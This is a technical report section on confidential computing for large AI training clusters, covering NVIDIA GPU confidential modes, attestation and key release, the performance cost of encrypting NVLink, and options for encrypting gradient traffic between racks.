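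An agent inside the virtual machine sends attestation evidence to a key broker outside the operator's control and receives the model's decryption key if the evidence passes. The virtual machine also downloads and unpacks the container images itself, so the host never holds them in plaintext. Policies limit which requests the virtual machine accepts from the host. NVIDIA leaves the application to protect storage, as it does the network between applications.

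The NVIDIA driver runs only inside the virtual machine, not on the host. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* states that someone must register the hash of the virtual machine's image with the service that stores reference values before the broker releases production keys. The developer should register it, because the operator could otherwise approve an image of its own.

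The rules are stricter than those for virtual machines alone. All GPUs on a host must be in confidential mode and belong to one confidential virtual machine, which rules out a split like Yin and Wang's. This hardly restricts training jobs, which take whole servers anyway. The first release for general use, version 1.0.0 according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, covers Protected PCIe, and the list of supported platforms also includes multi-GPU mode on the B200. The list omits the B300, although NVIDIA supports multi-GPU confidential mode on that server.

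### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal, a way to run protected workloads on dedicated physical servers owned by someone else. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, describes it as aimed at developers of frontier models.

On bare metal, the operator runs no hypervisor on the main processors, and the developer chooses and runs the operating system, drivers and training software. According to Jiemian News, hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access controls protect the model and data in memory and during execution. The security boundary is the edge of the server instead of the virtual machine, and it has to protect against the management controller, the DPU, the network and people in the building.

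A hypervisor also protects the operator from its tenants. On Vera Rubin racks, the DPU takes over part of this job, so the operator and the tenant each have their own computer inside the same server. NVIDIA connects the DPU directly to the network cards so that it can program them without the host's CPU.

Frontier developers have several reasons to want this. They rent whole servers for months, so they gain little from a hypervisor that divides servers among customers. They can tune the operating system and drivers for their own training code, choose when to update them, and run the same software at several cloud providers, which matters if they have to rent capacity wherever they can find it. NVIDIA also emphasises that developers can operate and verify the environment themselves and keep the provider outside the trust boundary.

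The main argument against bare metal is that the operating system normally has to trust the server's boot firmware, which runs first and can alter whatever it loads. SEV-SNP and TDX protect a virtual machine even when that firmware is hostile. Secure boot, a chain of signature checks like the GPU's, reduces the danger on bare metal. But Nertney and Mandakolathur note that many server makers preload certificates from operating system vendors such as Canonical, Red Hat and Microsoft. A passing check then shows that a known vendor signed the software, not that it is the software the developer chose. The developer also needs a remote measurement of everything that ran during startup, including the firmware. Eclypsium's attack through a DPU or management controller shows why those devices need the same scrutiny.

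NVIDIA's product page leaves these questions open:

- It does not explain whether the CPU encrypts the whole server's memory, or which CPU feature blocks the management controller and DPU from reading it.
- It does not list the components that the developer can attest, or name the party that holds the reference values for the motherboard's firmware.
- It does not explain whether the operator keeps the power to update firmware, which a provider normally needs for repairs.
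- It describes the product as a way to deploy models "on prem", whereas the headline announcing it covers cloud providers as well.

The announcement also covers the hardware in the example cluster. Jiemian News reports that NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, which include the cluster's GB300 model, and to the HGX and DGX Rubin NVL8 systems, which use x86 processors. Google Cloud is extending its support to instances built on GB300 NVL72 racks. The Jiemian report does not specify whether the racks support virtual machines, containers, bare metal or all of them. Bare metal would fit the racks best. Protected PCIe cannot work on them, because one virtual machine cannot own switches that 18 separately booted trays share, and NVIDIA's published CPU requirements for confidential virtual machines cover only Intel and AMD, not the racks' Grace CPUs.

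CoreWeave, a cloud provider, announced on the same day that it intends to extend confidential computing to its Rubin NVL8 servers, starting with selected bare-metal environments. It expects the servers in the last quarter of 2026.

### Comparing the modes

| Mode | CPU required | GPUs covered | Links with encryption | Components attested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | one Hopper or Blackwell GPU | CPU to GPU | CPU, GPU |
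| Protected PCIe | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | eight Hopper GPUs, with four switch chips | CPU to GPU; NVLink carries plaintext | CPU, GPUs, switch chips |
| Blackwell multi-GPU | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | up to eight on a B200 or B300 server | CPU to GPU, NVLink | CPU, GPUs; not Fabric Manager |
| Confidential Containers | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | all GPUs on a supported host, in one virtual machine | as in the GPU mode underneath | as in the GPU mode underneath, plus the virtual machine's image |
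| Confidential Bare Metal | no CPU TEE named | dedicated servers; exact systems unclear | unspecified | unspecified |

For a developer who already has H100 or H200 servers, Protected PCIe is adequate against other tenants and remote administrators. If the developer also worries about people with physical access, Blackwell with encrypted NVLink is the better choice, though other physical attacks remain possible. Containers are convenient and provide a ready-made way to release keys, but they don't change which links the hardware encrypts. Bare metal could become the natural choice for a frontier cluster, but a developer should first get written answers to the open questions.

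### Setting up a server

The steps below follow Nertney's guide for one H100 on an AMD server, with additions from later documents. The versions in the guide are old, but the order of the steps still applies.

1. Choose a combination of hardware, firmware and drivers that a supplier has tested. Lenovo Press, for example, lists a server with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, driver 570 and version 1.7.0 of the HGX firmware. NVIDIA's driver 580 needs version 1.8.0, so a developer who updates the driver has to update the firmware as well.
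2. In the server's BIOS, turn on memory encryption, SEV-SNP and the IOMMU, the hardware that controls which memory each device can reach.
3. Install a host operating system whose kernel supports confidential virtual machines, and check the startup log for confirmation that SEV-SNP is active.
4. From the host, switch the GPU to confidential mode and reset it. For Protected PCIe, switch all eight GPUs and the switches to that mode.
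5. Start the virtual machine with its GPU or GPUs attached, and install the NVIDIA driver. The driver needs certain cryptographic functions in the Linux kernel, some of which AMD's standard build left off.
6. Inside the virtual machine, run `nvidia-smi conf-compute -q` to see the mode, as NVIDIA recommends in its validated profile for virtual machines. Then attest the CPU, the GPUs and any switches before loading secrets.

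Only a host administrator can change the GPU's mode, so on a rented server the operator performs step 4. The tenant should treat the mode as unverified until attestation confirms it.

### Signs of misconfiguration

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Startup log demands SEV-SNP firmware 1.51 or later | old CPU firmware | update it and restart the host |
| The driver sees the GPU but accepts no work | nobody has set the GPU's ready flag | attest the GPU, then set the flag |
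| Attestation fails, but profiling tools work | GPU is in developer-tools mode | switch to full confidential mode and reset |
| A GPU or switch disappears after a power cycle | HGX firmware 1.6.0 | reboot, then install 1.8.0 or later |
| Protected PCIe runs up to 10% slower than expected | NCCL 2.26.2 | install 2.26.3 or later |
| Transfers stop during a long Protected PCIe job | the copy engine has run out of nonces | start a new virtual machine |
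| A virtual machine shuts down instead of rebooting | normal behaviour under SEV-SNP | start it again from the host |

In full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until someone sets the ready flag. In developer-tools mode the flag is already on, so a job that skips attestation starts normally, with no sign of the mistake, even though its performance counters are exposed. Even in full confidential mode, the flag doesn't prove that attestation happened, because a user can set it by hand. The key service should therefore require the signed attestation report instead of relying on the flag.

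## Encrypting the links between GPUs in a server and a rack

A GPU's firewall protects data only while it is in that GPU. During training, GPUs send much of their data to one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up link. Protected PCIe leaves this traffic in plaintext, so it is unsuitable for racks, or for developers who worry about someone tapping the links. In those cases the GPUs have to encrypt what they send.

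### Why scale-up links are the hardest to encrypt

A Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB/s over NVLink and receive 900 GB/s at the same time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai found that one core of a recent Intel server processor can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM. At that rate, one GPU's NVLink traffic would occupy 65 cores for encryption and another 65 for decryption. An 800 Gb/s network card would need about seven cores in each direction. The cryptography for NVLink therefore has to run either on dedicated circuits or on the GPU's own computing cores, which then have less time for training.

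Many messages are also small and urgent, especially in tensor and expert parallelism. Asad and Grunseid timed a small unencrypted write from one B200 GPU to another at 3.7 microseconds. They also found that setting up the cipher for a small transfer between the CPU and the GPU took 3 to 6 microseconds, whatever the transfer's size. A similar delay on NVLink would roughly double the time a small write takes.

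If every pair of GPUs has a separate key for each direction, a GPU must track 14 keys and their counters in an eight-GPU server and 142 in a 72-GPU rack. The whole rack uses 5,112 keys.

### What encryption adds to each transfer

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that AES-GCM, the cipher that protects the bounce buffer, covers all paths into and out of the GPU. They do not describe the format of an encrypted NVLink message, but any link protected with AES-GCM has to carry out these steps:

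1. **Agree on a key.** The two ends do this once per session. It lengthens startup and takes a little memory for each partner.
2. **Choose a nonce.** If both ends keep a message counter, the nonce does not have to cross the link. Otherwise it adds 12 bytes to each message.
3. **Encrypt.** AES turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, called a pad, which the sender combines with the data. The ciphertext is as long as the data, so this step uses no bandwidth. The sender can prepare pads in advance to save time, but it needs memory to store them.
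4. **Add a tag.** The sender computes a 16-byte tag over the message and attaches it, which takes bandwidth.
5. **Check the tag.** The receiver should not use the data until the tags match, so it has to hold the message in a buffer. This adds latency and takes memory.
6. **Advance the counters.** This blocks replayed messages, but the receiver must know which counter value belongs to each message, which is harder when messages take different routes. In an NVL72 rack, a GPU has one link to each of 18 switch chips, so it might need a separate counter for each link.

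For a message of m bytes, the tag makes up 16/(m + 16) of the traffic. The table applies this formula to a 900 GB/s link.

| Message size | Share taken by the tag | Data rate with tag | Data rate with tag and nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 5.9% | 847 GB/s | 811 GB/s |
| 4,096 bytes | 0.4% | 896 GB/s | 894 GB/s |

Larger messages waste less bandwidth, but the receiver has to wait for the whole message before checking it. Over a single NVLink link, which carries 50 GB/s in each direction, 256 bytes arrive in about 5 nanoseconds and 4,096 bytes in about 82.

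Fast links also use up nonces quickly. A GPU sending 256-byte messages at full speed sends 3.5 billion a second. A 32-bit counter would start repeating after 1.2 seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last about 166 years. The designer has to allot enough of the 96-bit nonce to the counter, or replace the key before the counter runs out.

### What happened when researchers encrypted gradients in software

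The most alarming figures for encrypted traffic between GPUs come from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The University of Southern California team first released the study in January 2025, before developers could use the encryption hardware in Blackwell's links. NVIDIA had not released drivers for encrypted training across several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own AES-GCM code for the GPU's ordinary computing cores. They encrypted gradients crossing NVLink between GPUs in one server, and used the CPU to encrypt training data crossing PCIe. They did not test a network between servers.

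The experiments used data parallelism to train the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and the language models BERT-Base, BERT-Large, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. On two GPUs, training steps took 1.97 to 16.78 times as long with encryption as without it. On four GPUs, they took 8.68 times as long on average, with a reported maximum of 41.64 times for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, the average was 16 times as long, and GPT-2 XL took 81.8 times as long.

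The four-GPU average is evidently a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. Both GPT-2 models ran about 42 times slower, so the ordinary mean of the six slowdowns would be at least 16.

Lee and colleagues trace the slowdown to three causes. The first is that a single all-reduce consists of many exchanges. In their ring all-reduce, each GPU divides its gradients into chunks and passes them around a circle. With n GPUs, adding up the chunks takes n − 1 steps, and giving every GPU the totals takes another n − 1. In each step, a GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the one it receives, so it performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations in total.

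The second cause is that this number rises with the number of GPUs. The amount of data rises much more slowly, because the chunks get smaller:

| GPUs | Cryptographic operations per GPU in one all-reduce | Data each GPU sends, relative to its gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.75 |
| 72 | 284 | 1.97 |

The third cause is that larger models need more all-reduces. PyTorch, the training software, starts sending gradients as soon as it has a batch of them, so the GPUs can communicate while they compute. ResNet-50 needed 5 all-reduces per step and GPT-2 XL needed 142. With four GPUs, each GPU performed 60 cryptographic operations per step for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL. Without encryption, GPT-2 XL's all-reduces took at most 2.6% of the step.

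To address this, the researchers sent fewer, larger batches by raising PyTorch's `bucket_cap_mb` setting. They measured how the overhead of protecting each transfer changed for GPT-2 XL on two GPUs. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Setting | Data per transfer | Transfers per step | Relative cost of each | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
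| 100 | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 400 | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

At the best setting, 400, GPT-2 XL still took 1.62 times as long on two GPUs as it did without encryption, and 3.03 times as long on four. The four-GPU figures are inconsistent, because Lee and colleagues report that the larger batches made encrypted training 7.31 times faster, which would reduce a 41.64-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold, not the 3.03-fold slowdown reported.

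These results are a poor guide to hardware encryption. Protecting a transfer nearly ten times as large added only 1.6 times as much overhead, so most of the overhead came from starting each operation, not from the amount of data. Circuits that encrypt data as it streams past should have overhead roughly proportional to the number of bytes. The GPT-2 tests also exaggerate the effect because each GPU processed only one example per step, which is little computation relative to about 6 GB of gradients for GPT-2 XL. The researchers checked their software against a real H100 in confidential mode and came within 16% on the ResNets and 1.3% on average for the language models. But they used a single GPU, so the check could not confirm how fast encryption between GPUs would run.

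The researchers also tested a method that stores only part of the model on each GPU, which is closer to how developers train very large models. On two GPUs, encryption made it take 21% longer. Each step used only five exchanges, which supports their advice to protect a few large messages instead of many small ones.

Computer architects had already proposed ways to reduce this overhead. *Supporting Secure Multi-GPU Computing with Dynamic and Batched Metadata Management*, a paper by Na, Kim, Lee and Huh presented at the computer architecture conference HPCA in 2024, examines the overhead of generating pads with a scheme designed for CPUs, and the bandwidth used by tags and counters. A GPU that prepares pads in advance needs a store of them for each partner. If the stores have a fixed size, a busy pair runs out while a quiet pair's pads sit unused, so it helps to adjust the stores as traffic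 changes. Batching lets one tag cover several messages. For example, one tag for sixteen 256-byte messages would reduce the tags' share of the data sent from 5.9% to 0.4%, but the receiver would have to wait for all sixteen before checking them. Lee and colleagues point out that Na's team tested only small benchmarks, which could not show the bottlenecks in large training jobs.

### Hardware encryption on Blackwell

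Blackwell's NVLink has its own cryptographic circuits. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, performance would not degrade because the circuits work at "(near) line speeds". Software support came later, and another user in the thread confirmed that eight B200s were working with NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

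Asad and Grunseid tested the speed claim on four B200s in one server, with confidential mode on and then off. They report a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, an operation in which every GPU sends different data to every other. But their bandwidth figures give larger losses, and the percentages below come from those figures.

| Test | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
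| Reads by the copy engines | 8,070 GB/s | 9,170 GB/s | −12% |
| Writes by the copy engines | 8,278 GB/s | 9,292 GB/s | −11% |
| Reads by the computing cores | 7,693 GB/s | 9,388 GB/s | −18% |
| Writes by the computing cores | 7,017 GB/s | 8,591 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 156 GB/s | 185 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 130 GB/s | 149 GB/s | −13% |
| Small write, median time | 14.5 µs | 3.7 µs | 3.9 times as long |

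The figures in the first four rows exceed the 3,600 GB/s that four GPUs can send at once, so they are presumably totals from separate tests of each pair. For the first row, twelve such tests would average about 670 GB/s with encryption and 760 GB/s without it.

A 16-byte tag on every 128 bytes would use 11% of the link, which is close to the loss for the copy engines, but the match may be a coincidence. For some jobs, the extra 11 microseconds on a small write is probably the more serious problem. If a training step contains 1,000 small writes that must run one after another, encryption adds about 11 milliseconds, which would matter in a step that takes a tenth of a second but hardly at all in one that takes several seconds.

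Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode slows whole training jobs on eight B200s by 10 to 13%. They tested two in-house models, one with 41 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, but the bandwidth loss alone probably does not explain it. An all-reduce with 16% less bandwidth takes 19% longer, so all-reduces would have to take up more than half of each step to slow it by 10%. Small-message delays may account for some of the rest. Launching work also takes longer in confidential mode, at about 16 microseconds per launch on a single GPU and 31 in an eight-GPU group, compared with about 3.5 without it.

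The result is still very different from the 81.8-fold slowdown that Lee and colleagues found on eight GPUs. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but software encryption probably caused most of that slowdown.

How a developer divides the model also affects how much throughput a confidential job loses. When Asad and Grunseid ran a trained model with tensor parallelism in its attention layers, which relate each word to the others, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as the input grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In another model without tensor parallelism in those layers, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and neither was being trained. But a developer should test whether a confidential job runs faster with less tensor parallelism, even if the same change would slow an ordinary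 one.

Fewer independent results exist for the newer B300. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s inside a confidential virtual machine, 57% of the link's nominal one-way speed. They did not repeat the test without encryption, so encryption may account for only a small part of the gap. In its own B300 tests, NVIDIA measured 1 to 7.5% lower throughput in confidential mode when running a trained model. Those figures include all the overhead of that mode, not just NVLink encryption, and do not cover training.

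### Whether the switches see plaintext

NVIDIA describes NVLink as encrypted, which could mean either of two designs. In end-to-end encryption, the sending GPU encrypts a message and only the receiving GPU can decrypt it, so the switch carries ciphertext. In hop-by-hop encryption, the switch decrypts each message and encrypts it again for the next link. Both designs protect the wires, but with hop-by-hop encryption a compromised switch chip can read or change everything that passes through it. Hop-by-hop encryption would therefore add the example cluster's 2,052 NVSwitch chips to the TCB.

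NVIDIA's public documents do not settle whether the NVLink switches hold encryption keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all data leaving a tenant's GPUs is encrypted and that the Blackwell mode encrypts the NVLink path, but they do not mention switch keys. NVIDIA's Blackwell product page mentions only "inline protection" over NVLink.

Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode blocks multicast, in which a GPU sends one message and the switch copies it to several others. This is the best evidence for end-to-end encryption. If each pair of GPUs has its own key, only one recipient could read a copied message, so NVIDIA would have to block multicast or give the recipients a shared key. However, NVIDIA may have blocked it for some other reason.

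NVIDIA advertises that its Blackwell NVLink switch can also add up values inside the network, using a system called SHARP. A switch ordinarily needs plaintext to add numbers, so a developer who wants end-to-end encryption may have to turn SHARP off. If a server could use SHARP over NVLink in confidential mode, its switches would almost certainly be decrypting data.

It is also unclear who creates and holds the NVLink keys. On an eight-GPU server, the driver in the tenant's virtual machine already has a secure session with each GPU, so it could generate the keys and distribute them. The GPUs could also negotiate keys with one another. Either method could keep the keys from the operator. If the operator's Fabric Manager, the program that configures the switches, distributed the keys, the operator could decrypt the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the driver and GPU agree on the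 keys for their session, but not how two GPUs agree on theirs.

Encrypting the links between GPUs is harder in a rack than in a single server because the driver in one compute tray controls only four of the 72 GPUs. Either the 18 drivers would have to cooperate, or the GPUs would have to authenticate one another across trays. Until NVIDIA documents its method, a developer should count the switches and Fabric Manager as part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

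### Vera Rubin and the encrypted rack

NVIDIA claims more protection for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it presents as a single security domain, than for Blackwell. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes a rack "with every bus encrypted in transit", and VentureBeat reports the same claim.

Encrypting this rack is harder because its links are faster. Each Rubin GPU has 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, twice as much as a Blackwell GPU, and the rack has 260 TB/s in total. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, encrypting what one Rubin GPU can send would take about 130 CPU cores.

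NVIDIA claims "near-unencrypted performance" at the scale of a rack, but gives no supporting measurements. The closest independent evidence is the Blackwell tests on four and eight GPUs, which found losses of 11 to 18% in bandwidth and 10 to 13% in training. Rubin may do better, but NVIDIA made a similar promise for Blackwell. A developer should ask for all-reduce and small-message results from a full rack, with and without encryption.

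The phrase "every bus" also leaves the question about switches open. StorageReview reports that the Rubin switches have built-in computing that speeds up operations across GPUs. NVIDIA does not specify whether this feature works in confidential mode, or whether the switches decrypt data to provide it. The answer matters more for Rubin because technicians can remove a switch tray for maintenance while the rack keeps running, which gives the operator's staff a routine reason to handle the switches during a confidential job.

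The October 2026 announcement extended confidential computing to Blackwell racks like the example cluster's, but NVIDIA's earlier *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists it as supported on the new Vera CPU and "NA" on the Grace CPU that those racks use. One explanation is that the GPUs are protected and the CPUs depend on the bare-metal design. In that case, the link from CPU to GPU would need as much scrutiny as NVLink. The published tests of encrypted NVLink used Intel servers with at most eight GPUs, so they do not show that encryption works across the cluster's 72-GPU racks.

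### AMD and Google

AMD's competing rack, Helios, connects its accelerators with Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), an open standard that several companies developed. VentureBeat contrasts AMD's emphasis on open standards with NVIDIA's integrated approach to confidential computing, but gives no details of how Helios encrypts its links. An open standard could make a link easier for outsiders to examine, but it would not prove that a particular product encrypts traffic by default or runs at full speed while doing so. A buyer should ask AMD the same questions about switches and keys.

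Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres. A developer who rents them would therefore normally rely on Google both to operate the hardware and to vouch for it. Even perfect link encryption would not keep Google out if Google controls the firmware or the keys. The developer would need a way to check the firmware that does not depend on Google alone.

### How to test that link encryption is on

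A developer cannot confirm encryption by checking that a training job runs, because the job looks the same either way. The following checks work from inside an eight-GPU Blackwell server:

1. Attest the GPUs and the virtual machine first, since the later checks rely on the driver giving honest answers.
2. Check the driver's reported mode. On their B300 server, Yin and Wang saw the driver report multi-GPU mode with NVLink encryption, and a developer should look for the same.
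3. Check that every GPU can reach the others over all 18 NVLink links, then measure the speed. Two GPUs should exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second. Yin and Wang found that, with NVLink disabled, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 MB/s.
4. Compare the results with the same server in ordinary mode. On B200s, small writes should take about four times as long with encryption. If they take the same time in both modes, encryption is probably off. Bandwidth is a weaker sign because it varies more between tests.
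5. Try to use NVLink multicast. It should fail in confidential mode.

The developer should restart the server between measurements, because Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a GPU in a bad state. In one early test, this made a 2% overhead look like 16%. The developer should also repeat the first three checks whenever the operator resets a GPU or reconfigures the switches, on every server in the cluster.

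These checks show that the GPUs are in the right mode and behave as encrypted GPUs should, but not what is sent over the link. Asad and Grunseid assumed the link was secure and measured only its speed. A direct test would send a known pattern between two GPUs and record the signals on both sides of a switch, then change some of the recorded bits and confirm that the receiver rejects the message. Few customers have equipment that can decode NVLink, so NVIDIA would probably have to help an independent laboratory run this test and let it publish the results.

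## Encrypting the network between racks

NVIDIA's NVLink encryption ends at the edge of the rack, but the example job also sums gradients between racks, over network cards, cables and switches that belong to the operator. Several standard protocols can encrypt this traffic. They differ in where the encryption starts and ends, which matters more than speed to a developer who distrusts the operator.

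### The path from one GPU to another

Training clusters move gradients by remote direct memory access (RDMA). As Oracle explains, RDMA lets one host move data straight into another host's memory, on the CPU or the GPU, with little work for either CPU. With GPUDirect RDMA, where the NIC reads and writes GPU memory itself, a gradient travels like this:

1. The sending GPU computes the gradient and leaves it in its own memory.
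2. The sending NIC reads it, normally over PCIe.
3. The NIC cuts it into packets. The transfer carries an address in the far GPU's memory and a 32-bit number, the remote key, that permits writing there.
4. The packets cross a switch near the sender, usually a second layer of switches, and a switch near the receiver.
5. The receiving NIC checks the remote key and writes the gradient into the far GPU's memory.

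On an ordinary network, the gradient is in plaintext throughout. The remote key is also in plaintext, so someone who can read and inject packets could write a false gradient into a GPU. The table shows what remains in plaintext under each kind of encryption, assuming that the NIC can read GPU memory directly.

| Place | MACsec | Encryption on the NICs (IPsec, PSP, Ultra Ethernet) | Encryption inside the GPU |
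|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext |
| PCIe link to the NIC | plaintext | plaintext | ciphertext |
| Sending NIC | plaintext | plaintext | ciphertext |
| Cables | ciphertext | ciphertext | ciphertext |
| Switches | plaintext | ciphertext | ciphertext |
| Receiving NIC and its PCIe link | plaintext | plaintext | ciphertext |

PCIe's own encryption, IDE, could protect the PCIe link in the first two columns, but the NIC would still handle plaintext.

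### GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode

The GPU's firewall is meant to stop other devices, including NICs, from reading its memory. NVIDIA has ruled out GPUDirect RDMA for its older confidential modes and has published little about the newer ones.

| Mode | GPUDirect RDMA | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | no | August 2025 release notes |
| Protected PCIe | no | August 2025 release notes |
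| Up to eight Blackwell GPUs | undocumented, probably no | July 2026 article describes slower CPU-to-GPU transfers but not RDMA |
| Confidential Containers | as in the GPU mode underneath | the containers use the same GPU modes |
| Confidential Bare Metal | undocumented | product page does not mention the network |
| Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks | undocumented | NVIDIA's claims cover CPUs, GPUs, NVLink and NVLink-C2C |

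NVIDIA may have something new for Rubin. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) listed a June talk on attestation that would cover "NVIDIA's multi-node solution for CC". The abstract does not describe the solution, and "multi-node" may refer only to nodes within one rack, since each rack contains 18 separately booted trays.

When GPUDirect RDMA is unavailable, the gradient passes through the encrypted bounce buffer into the virtual machine's private memory. An ordinary NIC cannot read private memory, so software in the virtual machine must copy the gradient into shared memory, which both the NIC and the operator's host can read.

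This makes encryption on the NIC nearly useless against the operator, because the host can read the plaintext in memory before the NIC encrypts it. NIC encryption would still stop another tenant or someone tapping a cable from reading the traffic. To keep the operator out, software in the virtual machine has to encrypt the gradient before copying it to shared memory.

Confidential virtual machines are not required to encrypt the data they send between racks. Linux automatically copies outgoing data for an ordinary NIC into shared memory without encrypting it. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, relies on the underlying network for encryption. A team could therefore run a standard training job in correctly attested virtual machines and expose every gradient to the operator, and the job would still run normally.

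Encrypting in software takes a lot of CPU time. The CPU has to decrypt each outgoing byte from the GPU and re-encrypt it for the network, and do the reverse for each incoming byte. At the 13.9 GB/s per core that Asad and Grunseid measured on an Intel processor, a GPU sending and receiving at 800 Gb/s in each direction would occupy about 29 cores, and eight GPUs would occupy about 230. In NVIDIA's own tests of a B300 server, the virtual machine had 256 virtual CPUs, but it may have had only 128 physical cores, since two virtual CPUs often share one. According to StorageReview, the example cluster's Grace CPUs have 72 cores each, so a tray of four GPUs has 144. Network encryption would take about 115 of them if Grace cores were as fast as the Intel ones.

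A NIC that could read private memory through TDISP would avoid this and encrypt at full speed, but it would also join the TCB.

Alternatively, the GPU could encrypt the gradient with a key that only the receiving GPU holds. The copy engines already encrypt everything they write to the bounce buffer, but with keys that each GPU shares only with its own driver, so the receiving GPU could not decrypt it. The developer would have to write encryption code for the GPU's computing cores, as Lee and colleagues did for NVLink. Their slowdowns came mostly from starting many small operations. Sending gradients between racks in large batches could reduce this overhead. Without GPUDirect RDMA, the CPU would still have to remove the copy engine's layer of encryption, but it could pass the inner ciphertext straight to shared memory, which would halve its cryptographic work.

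A bare-metal server has no hypervisor to read shared memory, so NIC encryption could be more useful there. But on Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA puts the NICs under the control of the operator's DPU. If the DPU's policies include encryption, the operator could switch it off or install its own keys.

### The protocols compared

MACsec, the IEEE 802.1AE standard, encrypts each Ethernet frame between two neighbouring ports. Each switch along the route decrypts the frame and encrypts it again before forwarding it. A port needs keys for only one neighbour, however large the cluster is, and MACsec adds at most 32 bytes per frame. It suits long cables outside the operator's buildings, and CoreWeave uses it on its backbone. Inside a training cluster, it would add every scale-out switch to the TCB. NVIDIA's eight-rack design has 44 of these switches. At the same ratio, 114 racks would need about 630, and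 the real number would probably be higher because larger networks need more layers of switches.

IPsec encrypts packets between two endpoints, which can be virtual machines or NICs. Switches can read the IP addresses but not the encrypted contents. Each pair of endpoints keeps a key, a counter and a record of recent packets for each direction. IPsec also hides the port numbers that switches use to spread traffic over parallel paths, so operators often add an unencrypted header for the switches to use.

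In 2022 Google published PSP, an encryption protocol it had developed for its own data centres. The packet format resembles IPsec's, but the receiving NIC does not have to store a key for each sender. It computes each packet's key from a master key and an identifier in the packet's header. The receiver gives the sender this key in advance over a secure connection. Only the sender has to store the key, and software can supply it with each transfer.

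The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, released the first version of its specification in 2025. The specification replaces the transport that RDMA normally uses on Ethernet and includes its own security layer. The members of a job form a secure domain and share one key, from which the NICs can derive a separate key for each sender.

InfiniBand offers much less protection. Its partition keys control which machines can communicate, and its remote keys control who can write to a region of memory, but both travel in plaintext. Its checksums catch accidental errors, but an attacker can recompute them after changing a packet. IPsec can protect ordinary IP traffic sent over InfiniBand, but RDMA bypasses that layer. NVIDIA offers the Vera Rubin NVL72 with either InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks, so a buyer should ask whether NVIDIA has added its own encryption to the InfiniBand version.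 If it hasn't, only encryption in the GPU or virtual machine will protect gradients sent between racks over InfiniBand.

| Option | Ends of the encryption | Keys in each NIC, at most | Who does the work | Lost or late packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | neighbouring ports | one neighbour's | NIC and every switch | frames stay in order on one link |
| IPsec | two hosts or NICs | 16,414 | CPU or NIC | receiver rejects very late packets |
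| PSP | two hosts or NICs | a few master keys, plus 8,207 for sending | CPU or NIC | transport above handles them |
| Ultra Ethernet security | two NICs | one group key, plus derived keys | NIC | designed for packets out of order |
| Encryption in the GPU | two GPUs | none | GPU | transport delivers complete messages |
| InfiniBand access keys | no encryption | not applicable | not applicable | transport handles them |

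For a developer defending against the operator, encryption in the GPU is the best of these options because it keeps the NICs out of the TCB, but it has the least support today. PSP or Ultra Ethernet on an attested NIC is the next best.

### How long a packet counter lasts

All the encryption options can use AES-GCM, so they must all avoid repeating a nonce. MACsec originally built its nonce from a port identifier and a 32-bit packet counter. An 800 Gb/s port sends about 66.7 million 1,500-byte frames per second, which uses up the counter's 4.29 billion values in about 64 seconds.

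The 1.1-second transfer in each training step of the example job takes about 73 million frames, so the counter would last 59 steps. If a step took ten seconds in all, the port would need a new key about every ten minutes. MACsec ports can agree on the next key before the old one expires. If that exchange fails, the port has to stop sending, and the all-reduce stalls. If a cluster stops at regular intervals, and more often when traffic is heavier, failed key exchanges may be the cause.

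A later version of MACsec uses a 64-bit counter, which would last about 8,800 years at the same speed. To save space, each frame carries only the lower 32 bits, and the receiver works out the rest. IPsec has a similar option. A developer should require 64-bit counters on any link this fast.

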